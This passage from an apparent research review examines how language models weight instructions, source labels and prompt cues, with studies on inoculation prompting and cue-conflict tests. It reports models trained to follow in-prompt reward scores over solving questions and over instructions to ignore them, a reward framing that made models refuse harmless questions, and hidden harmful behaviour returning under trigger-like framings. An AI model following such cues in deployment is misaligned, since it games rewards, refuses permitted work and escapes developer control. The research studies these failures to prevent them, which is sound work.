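The 90% floor assumes that the misplaced headings are spread evenly across question types. If they cluster above difficult questions, noise can also make a model ignore the heading on those questions, so experimenters should check the error rate for each type.

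OpenVLA-OFT's results on LIBERO-Object fit redundant instructions much better than noisy ones. For noise to explain compliance of 0 to 1%, nearly all of the training instructions would have to be irrelevant, but a policy without instructions succeeds there because each scene has one correct task. Redundancy also fits the finding in *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) that policies with missing or wrong instructions succeeded at least twice as often on visually clear tasks as on ambiguous ones.

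Removing the competing cue is harder with robots, because they need to see to move. When Xie and Alanwar blurred the camera images on LIBERO-Goal, completion of the instructed task fell from 97% to 11%, even though the instruction was intact. A fair test has to hide the visual details that identify the task but keep those the robot needs to carry it out.

Real training data may contain both problems, and retraining can then estimate the effect of each. If a model complies on 50% of difficult questions, and on 90% after retraining on a dataset that places the heading above every kind of question, redundancy probably accounts for the 40-point gain. Misplaced headings would explain the remaining 10-point shortfall, and removing the examples that contain them should eliminate it.

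## Learning which sources and labels to trust

Misplaced headings may all come from one part of the training data. Suppose a developer merges two equally large sets of answers, all under the heading "Answer in one sentence". Paid writers wrote the first set, and 99% of their answers are one sentence long. The second set comes from an old web forum, and only 60% of its answers are one sentence long. Overall, the heading matches 79.5% of the answers.

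If nothing visible distinguishes the two sets, the best a model can do is give a short answer a probability of 79.5% every time. Adding a line to each example that names its source, "writers" or "forum", lets the model learn a separate probability for each source, which lowers its average penalty.

| | Without a source line | With a source line |
|---|---|---|
| Best probability of a short answer, writers' examples | 79.5% | 99% |
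| Best probability of a short answer, forum examples | 79.5% | 60% |
| Average penalty | 0.51 | 0.36 |

With the source line, the system gives the writers' heading nearly full weight, although the heading is no more reliable on average than before. The line still helps if it names the wrong source a tenth of the time, when the best probabilities would be about 95% and 64%. Any consistent difference in layout or topic between the two sets would also serve as a label, even if nobody intended it.

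The training data never include the heading without a source line. If a user types it that way, the data don't determine whether the model will treat it like the writers' headings or like the forum's.

### Tags that mark reliable statements

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) provided an early demonstration that language models learn such labels. They gave famous people random aliases and fine-tuned a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters on two kinds of document. The first kind, definitions, linked an alias to a person, for example "xyz" to Cleopatra, and began with one of two tags, each a random string of six characters. The second kind contained questions and answers that referred to people only by alias, such as a question about what xyz did, answered "Queen".

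Definitions with the first tag always agreed with the answers, while those with the second tag never did. For example, a definition with the second tag might link "abc" to Socrates when the answers about abc described someone else. The tags had no meaning beforehand, so the model could learn which one was reliable only from this pattern.

In a second stage of training, the model saw definitions of new aliases but no questions about them. Some definitions carried the reliable tag and some the other tag, but all were correct. When the researchers then tested the model on questions about the new aliases, it answered better if the definition had carried the reliable tag. The difference was small but statistically clear over 20 runs. The model had learned to predict the text of both kinds of definition equally well, so the tag affected how much it used their content to answer questions.

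These tags affected what the model learned from later training, whereas a heading in a prompt affects only one response. When the researchers instead put each definition directly above its question, the model used the definition to answer, but the tags did not affect later learning.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues also varied how often the tags were right. When each tag went with true and false definitions equally often, the tags made no difference. As the tags became more dependable, the difference between their effects grew. When they were right 95% of the time, the model absorbed false definitions with the reliable tag more than true ones with the unreliable tag, even though its training questions showed which were false.

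One result remains unexplained. Some definitions in the second stage had a third tag that the model had never seen. When the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better on aliases defined with this new tag than on those defined with the reliable one. The model did better with the reliable tag when they mixed the data from both stages into a single run. A model therefore doesn't necessarily give an unfamiliar source a weight somewhere between those of the familiar ones, so it is hard to predict how it will treat the user's unlabelled heading.

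The researchers don't have a full explanation of the main effect either. They suggest that the first stage changes the model so that learning a definition with the reliable tag also moves its answers toward agreeing with that definition. In support, they found that the parameter changes from training on a definition and from training on its questions were more alike for the reliable tag, even before the model had trained on those definitions. Training with very large batches made the effect disappear, as this account predicts, but it also made the model worse overall.

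The model might instead recall an alias's tag when it answers and discount the definition accordingly. This seems less likely, because a simple classifier couldn't identify the tag from the model's internal activity. The effect also appeared in Llama 2 and in a network that classifies images of digits, but all of these experiments used artificial data.

### A score that always marks the right answer

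In a more recent paper, *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, Jia and Wu (2026) fine-tuned Qwen, Gemma and Llama models with eight to nine billion parameters on 8,000 multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. Each correct option was labelled "(Reward: 5)" and each wrong one "(Reward: 0)". The models were always trained to give the correct answer, which they could find either by solving the question or by looking for the 5.

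The researchers then ran a cue-conflict test by moving the 5 to a wrong option, and the models chose that option 97 to 100% of the time. Models trained on the same questions without scores chose it only 12 to 16% of the time. Training with "Temperature" or the invented word "Florp" in place of "Reward" had the same effect.

With no scores in the prompt, the models answered 72 to 78% of the questions correctly on average, slightly worse than models trained without scores. An ordinary accuracy test would therefore give almost no sign that one misplaced number could control nearly every answer.

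Jia and Wu also varied how often the score marked the correct option in training, while keeping every training answer correct. When the score marked a wrong option on a test of science questions, a Qwen model followed it 5.3% of the time after training with scores that were right half the time, and 94.6% of the time after training with scores that were always right. On maths questions, where they tested more closely spaced levels of reliability, the steep part of the rise was centred at a reliability between about 86% and 94%, depending on the model.

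An ideal observer would also switch sharply. The formula for a prompt that contradicts a stored fact applies, under the same assumptions, when the score and the model's own answer disagree. A model that always picks the likelier option should therefore follow the score once the score is right more often than the model's own answers. On the maths questions, models trained with scores that were right half the time answered 81 to 87% of them correctly without scores, so the switch should come at about that reliability. It came at a slightly higher one. Because a model is surer of some answers than others, the rise should be gradual rather than a single jump. Jia and Wu suggest instead that following the score may be easier to learn than solving the question, but they didn't test this.

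On the maths questions, accuracy without the scores fell to between 32 and 41% after training with perfect scores, which the formula doesn't explain. Perhaps the models could rely on the scores and so had little need to learn to answer the questions themselves, much as Kim and colleagues' networks lost the ability to read the prompt once they could rely on memory. Jia and Wu don't offer a cause, and the two sets of questions differed in format and training settings.

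A label needs to appear in only a few training examples to gain influence. In one experiment, scores appeared in about 60 of 6,000 training examples. They were always right where they appeared, but nearly useless when averaged over the whole dataset. When the score was on a wrong option during testing, the Gemma model's accuracy was 47.8%, compared with 81.5% for a model that had never seen scores. This comparison is approximate because the models took tests of different sizes. When scores appeared in 10% of training examples, accuracy on the same kind of test was 8.0%.

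The models also generalized to labels they had not seen in training. A Qwen model trained with the label "Reward" followed misplaced star ratings 91% of the time and misplaced quality labels 80% of the time. It followed a number labelled "Cost" only 23% of the time, so its behavior still depended on the label's wording.

In a control, a Qwen model fine-tuned only on general instructions, without any scores, already followed misplaced scores in 59.7% of its answers. Training with scores may therefore have partly preserved an existing tendency that ordinary training on the questions would have suppressed.

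### The same dependence after preference tuning

Jia and Wu also trained the Qwen model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of responses without a separate reward model. In each pair, the preferred response was the correct letter and the other was a wrong letter. As in the earlier formula for reinforcement learning, β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point.

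These models tended to begin with a long explanation, and the test cut them off before they reached an answer. The researchers therefore measured which letter each model ranked highest as its next token.

| Training | Wrong option ranked first when it has the high score | Same option ranked first without scores |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 99.0% | 6.0% |
| DPO, β = 0.05 | 80.9% | 6.0% |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 61.9% | 14.0% |

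Preference tuning can therefore create the same dependence, and a stronger penalty seems to reduce it. But the comparison is rough. With β = 0.1, the model leaned towards option A even without scores, and with β = 0.5 it ranked A first on every question, so the measure was uninformative. The fine-tuned model was also trained with a higher learning rate. The results don't show how often the preference-tuned models would have followed the score in a complete answer.

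### Why an instruction to ignore the score did nothing

When Jia and Wu added a test-time instruction to ignore the scores, the Qwen model still followed the misplaced score on 97% of questions and the Gemma model on all of them. The instruction corrected five of Qwen's 300 answers. Jia and Wu tested only one wording, so another might work better. The result is what one would expect, since the scores were never wrong in training. Similarly, Nguyen and colleagues' networks that had seen only relevant descriptions kept using a description when the worked examples contradicted it.

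The researchers then put the instruction to ignore the scores into every training example, but the scores still always marked the correct option. After this training, the models followed a misplaced score 99.4 to 99.9% of the time, even when the prompt included the instruction.

Thousands of repetitions in training make the instruction less effective, even though every answer in the data is correct. A model that obeys it has to solve each question unaided, and might give the correct option a probability of 78%, for an average penalty of 0.25. Disobeying the instruction and picking the option marked 5 brings the penalty close to zero, so training moves the model towards disobedience.

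The instruction was in every example, so it also carried no information about the response. The model could learn that the instruction accompanies answers that match the score, but no example contained an answer for which the score was wrong and the instruction was right.

A model would have more reason to follow the instruction if training included examples in which the two disagree. If the score marked one of the five options at random whenever the instruction appeared, a model that followed the score would be right only 20% of the time. It would do better by solving the question, and the instruction would show it when to do so. Jia and Wu point out that their training included no such examples. They also note that the experiment doesn't show whether the models understood the instruction.

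Models can similarly fail to act on a statement about a source's reliability. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), models shifted towards a source's answer even when told in the prompt that the source was right 0% of the time.

Text in a system prompt can gain the same kind of control over a model's behavior as a score. In an exploratory test, Jia and Wu trained models on ordinary responses under system prompts that described good responses as earning "reward", "points" or "florps". The test prompts offered the reward for refusing a harmless question. Qwen and Gemma refused every time, and Llama refused between 79% and 100% of the time. Models trained without this framing never refused.

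### Using a framing to contain unwanted behaviour

Developers can use this kind of control when training data shows a behaviour they want together with one they don't, as it often does. Inoculation prompting adds an explicit request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts, then leaves that request out when people use the model. Two groups, Tan and colleagues and Wichers and colleagues, described the method in October 2025 in separate papers titled *Inoculation Prompting*.

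Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and entirely in capital letters. Normally the model picks up both habits. But when the training examples included the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered ordinary questions in English, though often still in capitals.

Another of their experiments closely resembles the example of the writers and the forum. Half the training answers were in Spanish and half in French, and a model trained on them without a framing prompt used Spanish about 60% of the time. The researchers then added the prompt "You always speak in Spanish" to the Spanish half only. The resulting model reliably answered in French when the prompt was absent. The prompt had worked as a label for the Spanish half, and the model's default behaviour came from the French half.

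Tan and colleagues suggest that the framing works by making the unwanted behaviour less surprising. If the framing raises the probability of Spanish from 1% to 95%, the training pressure towards Spanish drops from 0.99 to 0.05, so training does little to change how the model behaves without the framing. The framing doesn't mention capitals, so they remain surprising, and the model learns to use them generally.

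A learned association can substitute for an explicit request. Tan and colleagues first taught a Qwen model to answer in Spanish under the prompt "You are Bob" and in capitals under "You are Alice". Later, the Bob prompt was about as effective at keeping Spanish contained as a direct request for Spanish. The Alice prompt had a weaker effect on capitals, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

Wichers and colleagues tested the method on more practical problems, including code written to pass only the test shown in the prompt. A Qwen model trained only on such code wrote correct solutions more often than before training if the examples came with the best framings. In four of five cases, prompts that drew out more of the unwanted behaviour before training also tended to limit it more when used in training, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. The fifth case was a pretrained Qwen model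 that didn't follow the prompts, so the researchers couldn't rank them.

Small differences in a prompt's wording can matter a lot. For a model learning to agree with users, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond". *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), which proposes an alternative to prompts, found that requests for harmful behaviour often failed to produce it, possibly because safety training led the models to refuse.

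Inoculation prompting can also create unreliable instructions. If a developer adds "write a mean response" to examples whose responses are polite, the instruction is wrong every time. Wichers and colleagues tested this by adding their inoculation prompts to clean data. Performance on the tasks didn't fall significantly. But a model trained this way on Reddit replies became worse at following instructions in general, as one would expect if it had learned to discount them. A model trained this way on code showed no such decline.

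### When the framing comes back

If a framing always accompanied a behaviour in training, restoring the framing should restore the behaviour. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen models on harmful advice under the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". On questions unrelated to the training topics, the smaller model gave harmful answers 1.2% of the time without a system prompt and 48.1% with the training prompt.

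That prompt asks for harm, so some of the increase might be obedience, but innocent prompts can have the same effect. *Conditional misalignment* describes versions of GPT-4.1 trained on a small set of answers matching Hitler's biography, with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When asked their name with no system prompt, these models almost never answered "Hitler", compared with 31% of the time for models trained without the framing. With the training prompt, they gave that answer nearly every time. They also gave it often under the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters". With a second, differently worded framing, the behavior returned only under very similar prompts, so the size of this problem is hard to predict.

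To find out which prompts bring a behaviour back, Kwon and colleagues compared the model's internal activity just before it answered each prompt with its activity on the training examples. In the smaller model, this similarity had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the rate of harmful answers, compared with 0.67 for similarity between the texts. When the contained behaviour was writing in capitals, the correlations were 0.90 and −0.24. Two prompts can therefore look different to a reader and still produce similar activity in the model. The researchers haven't shown, for instance by changing this activity directly, that it causes the behaviour.

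A framing may come to control a behaviour without describing it. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (Riché and Warncke, 2026) reports experiments that added irrelevant sentences to training prompts, such as a fact about the planet Venus. In some experiments, removing the sentence suppressed what the model had learned, including behaviour the researchers wanted to keep. In others, removing it made no difference or had the opposite effect. Tan and colleagues had found that irrelevant prompts didn't work, so the result seems to depend on the task. Riché and Warncke usually trained only one model per condition, so individual differences between conditions are uncertain.

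Riché and Warncke also replaced the single framing with thousands of paraphrases, so that no fixed wording could serve as a label. This usually restored the wanted behaviour, but in most experiments it also brought back some of the unwanted behaviour. They conclude that part of the method's apparent success comes from testing the model without text that was always present in training, but they couldn't say how large that part is.

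Training a model on its own answers can reduce the framing's effect on its later behavior. *Conditional misalignment* reports an experiment in which GPT-4.1 learned to give wrong answers to trivia questions under a framing that requested them. With the framing restored, it gave harmful answers to other questions 21.6% of the time if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% of the time if GPT-4.1 had written them. In the second case, similarly worded prompts no longer had any effect. Training a Qwen model on its own answers didn't help. The finding matters in practice because Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in reinforcement learning, where its models also learn from their own responses.

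A label with no earlier meaning might be less likely to leak. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, invented a token for a "quarantine" mode. Before any instruction tuning, they trained a model with 120 billion parameters on documents in which AI systems misbehave in this mode but act normally outside it. They then fine-tuned it on dangerous advice with the token in the system prompt. Without the token, the model gave dangerous advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model given neither the documents nor the token.

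But the token did not fully confine the behavior. A system prompt that mentioned "quarantine mode" in ordinary words, without the token, raised the rate to 51%, while "sandbox" raised it to 38% and "simulation" to 43%. None of these prompts had any effect before the fine-tuning. Ordinary inoculation prompting contained the dangerous advice better and prevented other kinds of harm about as well.

The rate of dangerous advice was lowest after training on 300 million tokens of these documents and had risen again by 1.8 billion. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that models struggle to learn conditional statements from documents, so that with enough repetition the examples of bad behaviour outweigh the statement that they belong to a special mode. However, when reinforcement learning rewarded only dangerous advice, training on the documents with the widest range of bad behaviour kept it contained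 in every run, while inoculation prompting failed to do so in at least one.

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) treats the old framing as a trigger to remove. After inoculation, the model trains on prompts that contain the framing, with the answers it would give without the framing as targets. This deliberately teaches the model to discount the framing, because the framing no longer predicts any difference in the response.

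## Measuring the weight a model gives to an instruction

A compliance rate is a poor measure of the weight a model gives to an instruction, because the rest of the prompt may lead the model to comply anyway. Ernst and Banks's method for studying sight and touch avoids this problem by making two cues conflict, and researchers have adapted it to language models.

### A cue-conflict test, step by step

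Xie and Alanwar, who swapped robots' instructions, also gave a close copy of the human experiment to models that take both images and text. The model has to estimate where a marker sits on a line from 0 to 1. A picture shows the marker as a red blob on a ruled line, and a sentence gives its position as an exact number or a range, such as "between 0.5 and 0.7". Blurring the blob makes the picture less reliable, and widening the range does the same for the sentence.

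The experimenters start by measuring the model's error with each cue alone. Suppose the typical (root-mean-square) error is 0.06 with the picture and 0.03 with the sentence. The inverse-variance formula then gives the ideal weight of the picture:

$$w = \frac{0.03^2}{0.06^2 + 0.03^2} = 0.2$$

The next step is to make the two cues conflict slightly. The picture shows the marker at 0.50, while the sentence gives a range centred on 0.60. An ideal observer would answer 0.58. If the model's answers average 0.59, they lie only a tenth of the way from the sentence's value to the picture's, so the picture's actual weight is 0.1. The conflict has to be small because the model may reasonably treat cues that differ widely as coming from different sources.

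Finally, the experimenters repeat the test at other levels of reliability. If a wider range raises the sentence's error to 0.12, the ideal weight of the picture rises to 0.8. If the measured weight rises only from 0.1 to 0.4, it has changed by 0.3 instead of 0.6, a slope of 0.5. A slope of 1 means that the model adjusts fully to changes in reliability, but the model could still have a constant bias, such as always giving the picture 0.1 too little weight.

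### Blending or switching

An average weight of 0.3 for the picture can arise in two ways. If the picture shows 0.50 and the sentence gives 0.60, a model that blends the cues answers 0.57 every time. A model that copies the sentence on 70% of trials and reads the picture on the other 30% also averages 0.57, although it never gives that answer.

Blending the two cues is more accurate than switching between them. Suppose their errors are independent, with expected squared errors of 3 for the sentence and 7 for the picture. The ideal weight of the picture is then 0.3, and blending has an expected squared error of 0.7² × 3 + 0.3² × 7 = 2.1. Switching, which copies the sentence 70% of the time and the picture 30% of the time, has an expected squared error of 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 7 = 4.2. This is twice as large as the error from blending, and worse than always copying the sentence. Experimenters can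 tell blending from switching by looking at individual answers, or by checking whether having both cues reduces the error as much as blending would.

Xie and Alanwar found a lot of copying. Between 39% and 78% of the answers repeated the exact midpoint of the stated range.

For an instruction such as "Answer in French", switching is the sensible behaviour, since a reply that is 30% French would satisfy nobody.

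### Results with pictures and text

Xie and Alanwar tested six open models on 36 combinations of picture and sentence quality, with 250 trials for each. They compared the measured weights with two ideals. The first is a simple formula that treats a range such as "between 0.5 and 0.7" as a bell curve around its midpoint. The second is better because it rules out positions outside the range and treats all positions inside it as equally likely, so it mostly follows the picture when the picture puts the marker well inside the range.

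| Model | Slope against the simple ideal | Slope against the better ideal |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.61 | 0.35 |
| Idefics3-8B | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 0.23 | 0.11 |

All six models adjusted in the right direction, but by too little. The prompt told them to combine the two sources. When the researchers removed that instruction for five of the models, the slopes ranged from 0.21 to 0.71, and four of the five rose. These models therefore didn't need the instruction in order to adjust.

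Stored knowledge is harder to test in this way because experimenters can't remove it from the model. Xie and Alanwar recoloured objects in photographs, such as a banana turned purple, and asked models for the colour of either "the banana" or "the object". On clean images, naming the object made the models 4 to 9 percentage points less likely to report the colour shown. They also tried to predict the ideal answer from each model's expectations about colour, but the prediction failed a calibration check, so they couldn't measure how far the models were from ideal.

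*Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* (Ma, Wang and Fountas, 2025) introduced BayesBench, a benchmark in which nine models estimated the position of a marker, the ratio of two lines, the distance between the ends of a winding path and the duration of a conversation. The first three tasks came as text, as a picture, or as both. The text and picture always described the same thing and were never deliberately made to conflict. The researchers compared each model's answers when it had both cues with its answers when it had only one.

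On the path task, GPT-5 Mini's error was 0.01 with text and 0.2 with the picture, where 1 is the error from always guessing the middle of the range. If the errors are independent, the ideal weight for the picture is about 0.0025, so the model could have ignored it. But the picture still affected the model's answers, making them worse than an ideal combination would be. A model can therefore read one cue very accurately and still fail to discount a less reliable one.

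By contrast, Llama-4 Maverick had a lower error than the best weighted average of its separate answers. The formula gives only the best weighted average, and a model that sees both cues at once may be able to combine them in a more complicated way, so failing to match the formula's weights is not always a mistake.

BayesBench also has a consistency score, which measures whether models rely less on the current stimulus when it is blurred, or when they have more information about what is typical. The score covers 15 such comparisons and can range from −15 to 15. GPT-5 Mini scored about 12 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite about 1. The score counts only the direction of each change, not its size.

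### Separating weight from the strength of the evidence

When a model has to choose between two answers, there is no position between the cues to measure. Barua and colleagues used log-odds instead. They collected 2,765 questions for which a passage and a picture supported different answers, and tested four open models. They blurred the picture to six degrees and replaced words in the passage to six degrees, which made 36 combinations. Their rule for predicting a model's choice is

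$$s = \beta_T e_T + \beta_V e_V + \pi_0$$

Here s is the log-odds of choosing the passage's answer over the picture's when the model has both, and π₀ is the log-odds when it has neither. The evidence from the passage, $e_T$, is how much the passage alone changes the log-odds, and $e_V$ is the same for the picture. The two β terms are the weights, which the researchers fitted to the data.

The researchers fitted the weights on conditions in which at most one cue was degraded, then used them to predict the models' choices on new questions with both cues degraded. The rule explained 69% to 86% of the variation, depending on the model. A rule that always followed the more confident cue explained 22 to 35 percentage points less, so the models' probabilities reflected both cues. The fitted weights also predicted choices well when they degraded the cues differently, by blacking out parts of the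 picture and making the passage less relevant.

The ratio of the text weight to the picture weight varied from 0.56 to 1.45. On one set of photographs, Qwen3.5-4B gave text about two-thirds of the weight it gave pictures, but still tended towards the text's answer because the passages stated their answers outright and provided nearly three times as much evidence as the pictures. How often a model's answer agrees with a cue is therefore a poor measure of the weight the model gives that cue.

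The same calculation could work for an instruction. Suppose the odds of a one-sentence answer to a question are 1 to 9. The heading "Answer in one sentence" raises them to 9 to 1, multiplying them by 81. Without the heading, a long answer earlier in the conversation lowers them to 1 to 81, dividing them by 9. If both cues keep their full influence when they appear together, the odds should be even.

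Now suppose that the odds with both cues are only 1 to 3. The heading may have a weight of 0.75, since 81 to the power of 0.75 is 27, or the earlier answer may have a weight of 1.5, since 9 to the power of 1.5 is also 27. One conflict can't distinguish these explanations, so an experimenter would have to vary the strength of each cue, as Barua and colleagues did.

This method could also miss a discount learned from unreliable training data. A model trained on a heading that was right 99% of the time might raise the odds to 99 to 1 when the heading appears alone, while another model raises them to only 9 to 1. That difference is in the evidence term, and the models could both have a β of 1, because β compares the heading's influence in a conflict with its influence alone. Finding the discount requires an outside standard for how much influence the heading should have.

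### Stating the reliability in the prompt

Nguyen and colleagues, who trained small Transformers on descriptions of known reliability, also worked out how much weight a pretrained language model should give a description by putting its reliability in the prompt. The model had to guess the next number in a series. The numbers scattered around a hidden mean with a standard deviation of 60, and the prompt listed one, two or four of them as examples. The prompt also included a description of the mean, for instance that it came from a normal distribution centred on 510 with a standard deviation of 10. Such a description is as precise as (60/10)² = 36 examples. With four examples in the prompt, an ideal observer would give the description a weight of 36/(36 + 4) = 0.9.

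The researchers again measured how many examples the description was worth, and the table gives the median over the three prompt lengths. For the last two columns, the prompts stated a 10% chance that the description was wrong, which was also how often it was wrong in the test.

| | Always right, no reasoning | Always right, with reasoning | Right 90% of the time, no reasoning | Right 90% of the time, with reasoning |
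|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal observer | 34.6 | 34.6 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 10 | 35 | 0.9 | 4.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.8 | 35 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | not tested | 28 | not tested | 3.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2.0 | 35 | not tested | not tested |

Without reasoning, no model reached a third of the ideal value for this very specific description, although the prompt contained everything they needed. With reasoning, four of the six models tested came very close to the ideal observer's error. One of these four, Qwen3.5 9B, is not in the table because no number of examples alone made it as accurate as the description did. One model that did not come close, gpt-oss-20b, made arithmetic mistakes.

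A control showed that the reasoning models used the stated precision. The researchers kept the same accurate descriptions but stated their standard deviation as 30 instead of 10. The ideal value fell to 13.7, and the values for GPT-6 Sol, Opus 4.6 and Gemma fell to between 11 and 14.

When the description was right 90% of the time, a predictor got most of the description's value by noticing when the examples contradicted it. A predictor that kept its trust at 90% whatever the examples showed got a benefit equal to only 0.3 examples. GPT-6 Sol and Opus 4.6 did little better than that without reasoning, but matched the ideal observer when they reasoned.

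To update the weight they gave the description, the reasoning models needed to know what would be true if it were wrong. In the tests above, the prompt said the mean would then be a random whole number from 100 to 999. Nguyen and colleagues also tried prompts that gave the description a 50% chance of being right and said the mean was otherwise "unknown". In cases where updating and keeping a fixed weight led to clearly different answers, at most 5% of GPT-6 Sol's replies to these prompts were closer to the updating answer, compared with at least 92% when the prompt specified the alternative. Few real prompts explain what the user would want if an instruction turned out to be misplaced.

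Wording also affected the weight. Without reasoning, Gemma 4 12B gave a weight of 0.34 to a description that mentioned a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 60, but 1.00 to one that gave the mean as "about" some number, "give or take 60". The ideal weight for the first wording was 0.50, while the second is too informal to have an exact ideal. A test with a single wording may therefore be a poor guide to how a model treats the same information when it is worded differently.

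The experiment closest to an ordinary instruction used rules stated in words. The model sorted messages into two folders according to one of 60 possible filing rules. A note gave part of the rule, for example that messages in folder A must request a payment, and narrowed the possibilities to two. When the model had two sorted messages as examples, the note was worth 11.4 examples to an ideal observer, 9.9 to Haiku 5.5 and 9.5 to GPT-6 Sol, both with reasoning. In another version, the note had a 50% chance of being irrelevant. With four sorted messages, 99% of Haiku's predictions and 87% of GPT-6 Sol's were closer to those of an observer that updates its trust in the note than to those of one whose trust is fixed. Without reasoning, GPT-6 Sol's figure was 45%.

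### Recognizing a reliable source without relying on it

A model may give a reliable cue too little weight because it hasn't recognized that the cue is reliable. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) tested separately whether 13 models recognized which source was more reliable and whether they used that information. In each scenario, two sources disagreed about a fact, such as the location of an object. Trusted checks had confirmed seven of one source's eight earlier reports and four of the other's eight. The researchers asked the model which source had the better record and, in a separate conversation, asked it to choose between the two claims. They then swapped the sources' records and measured how far the choices shifted.

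| Model | Identified the better source | Shift in choices after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points |

If the track records are the sources' true reliabilities and nothing else favours either claim, the odds are 7 to 1 in favour of the better source's claim. An ideal observer would then always choose that claim, so swapping the records would shift its choices by 100 points. Other features had more influence on some models. Swapping the records shifted Qwen3.5-27B's choices by less than one point, while changing the order of the reports shifted them by 44 points.

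Changing the prompt partly corrected this. Restating the relevant facts before the choice raised Qwen3.5-27B's shift from 1.0 to 25.6 points. Setting the facts out in a structured record made no further difference, but adding a rule for weighing the evidence raised the shift to 64.4 points. The same changes never raised the smaller Qwen3.5-9B's shift above 0.6 points, although the model usually identified the better source.

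Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, gave models multiple-choice questions along with a source that endorsed a wrong option, and stated the source's reliability as a percentage. The models answered without extended reasoning. The table shows how often they switched to the wrong option on questions they had answered correctly without the source.

| Model | Source right 20% of the time | 50% | 90% |
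|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% |

Qwen followed a source that was usually wrong as often as one that was usually right, which is hard to defend. It is less clear which of the other models did best. GPT-5.4 resisted the wrong answers, but it had answered only 46% of all the questions correctly by itself, so it should often have deferred to a source that was right 90% of the time. The ideal rate depends on how confident a model was in each answer, which Ravikiran and Vohra didn't measure.

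Models can adopt an answer even when they are able to recognize it as wrong. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, gave 12 models candidate answers from sources such as tools and users. On problems that required making a set of logical statements true, the models could reject invalid solutions when asked to check them. But they adopted 93% to 100% of the solutions they had rejected when given the same solutions as suggestions.

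Kawada and Kellis also measured how much weight models gave to their own initial answers in arithmetic. Under Bayes' rule, this weight should be 1, meaning that a model adds the new evidence to its full initial log-odds. The nine models they measured had weights between 0.20 and 0.65. Suppose a model favours 127 over 137 by 100 to 1, and a calculator then reports 137. A weight of 0.4 reduces the model's initial odds to about 6 to 1 before the evidence from the report is added. The model can then switch to 137 even if it doesn't overestimate the calculator's reliability.

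### Looking inside the model

Internal measurements can show whether information about an instruction is present in a model, but its presence is different from the weight the model gives the instruction. *The System Prompt Illusion* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared the internal activity of 17 models with and without 20 system prompts. In the 14 smaller models, a simple classifier could identify the type of prompt from the activity at every layer, with an average accuracy of 97.8%. Prompts that assigned a persona, such as a Shakespearean actor, substantially changed the activity in about half of the layers. Safety rules did so in only 7% of layers, about the same as minimal prompts.

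Usama and Chang conclude that the models register safety rules but don't act on them deeply. However, their 100 test questions covered general topics, so the safety rules may seldom have applied. A persona affects nearly every reply, but a rule against helping with weapons shouldn't change an answer about geography, even if the model gives the rule full weight. Measuring that weight would require asking the model for help that the rule forbids.

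Changing a model's internal activity gives better evidence of influence than reading it. Kawada and Kellis could read from a Llama model's activity whether it judged a suggested answer to be wrong, but altering that signal barely changed its decision. A similar change did affect the decision in a Gemma model, which had similar information available.

### Why a measured weight doesn't reveal its cause

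Most of these tests use positions, numbers or facts, whose true values let experimenters calculate the ideal weight. A behavioural rule such as "Answer in one sentence" has no true value, so its ideal weight depends on how often the people who write it want a short answer, and researchers would have to ask them. If 99% do, and a model follows the rule 90% of the time when answering questions that suggest no particular length, it gives the rule too little weight for its current users.

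That gap still wouldn't show why the model discounts the heading. Misplaced headings in the training data could cause the discounting, but so could accurate headings that the model seldom needed, or judges who preferred longer answers. The tests in this section can't separate these causes because they used finished models and didn't vary the training data. To separate them, researchers would have to train copies of a model on data that differ only in how often the heading is wrong, then give every copy the same cue-conflict test.

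## How unreliable instructions are in real training data, and whether that explains failures

Misplaced instructions can explain a model's failures only if its training data contain enough of them. For a rule that a model never follows unless asked, the base rate b is zero, so the compliance rate q = p + (1 − p)b equals p, the rule's reliability in training. In ANCHOR, Zhu and colleagues' test of coding agents, the best system met about 70% of individual constraints. If misplaced instructions were the only cause of its failures, about 30% of comparable training instructions would have to be misplaced.

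### Answers that miss a requirement

Many fine-tuning datasets consist of answers that another model wrote, and models often miss requirements. *IF-RewardBench* (2026), a test of how well judges check constraints, gives some idea of how often. It collected eight responses from a single model for each of 842 instructions, and these followed 74.6% of the constraints. A developer who trained on such responses without checking them would teach the new model to follow constraints about three-quarters of the time.

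Ordinary training data probably contain fewer violations than that. The builders dropped responses they couldn't rank against another response to the same instruction, which would tend to remove instructions the model followed every time.

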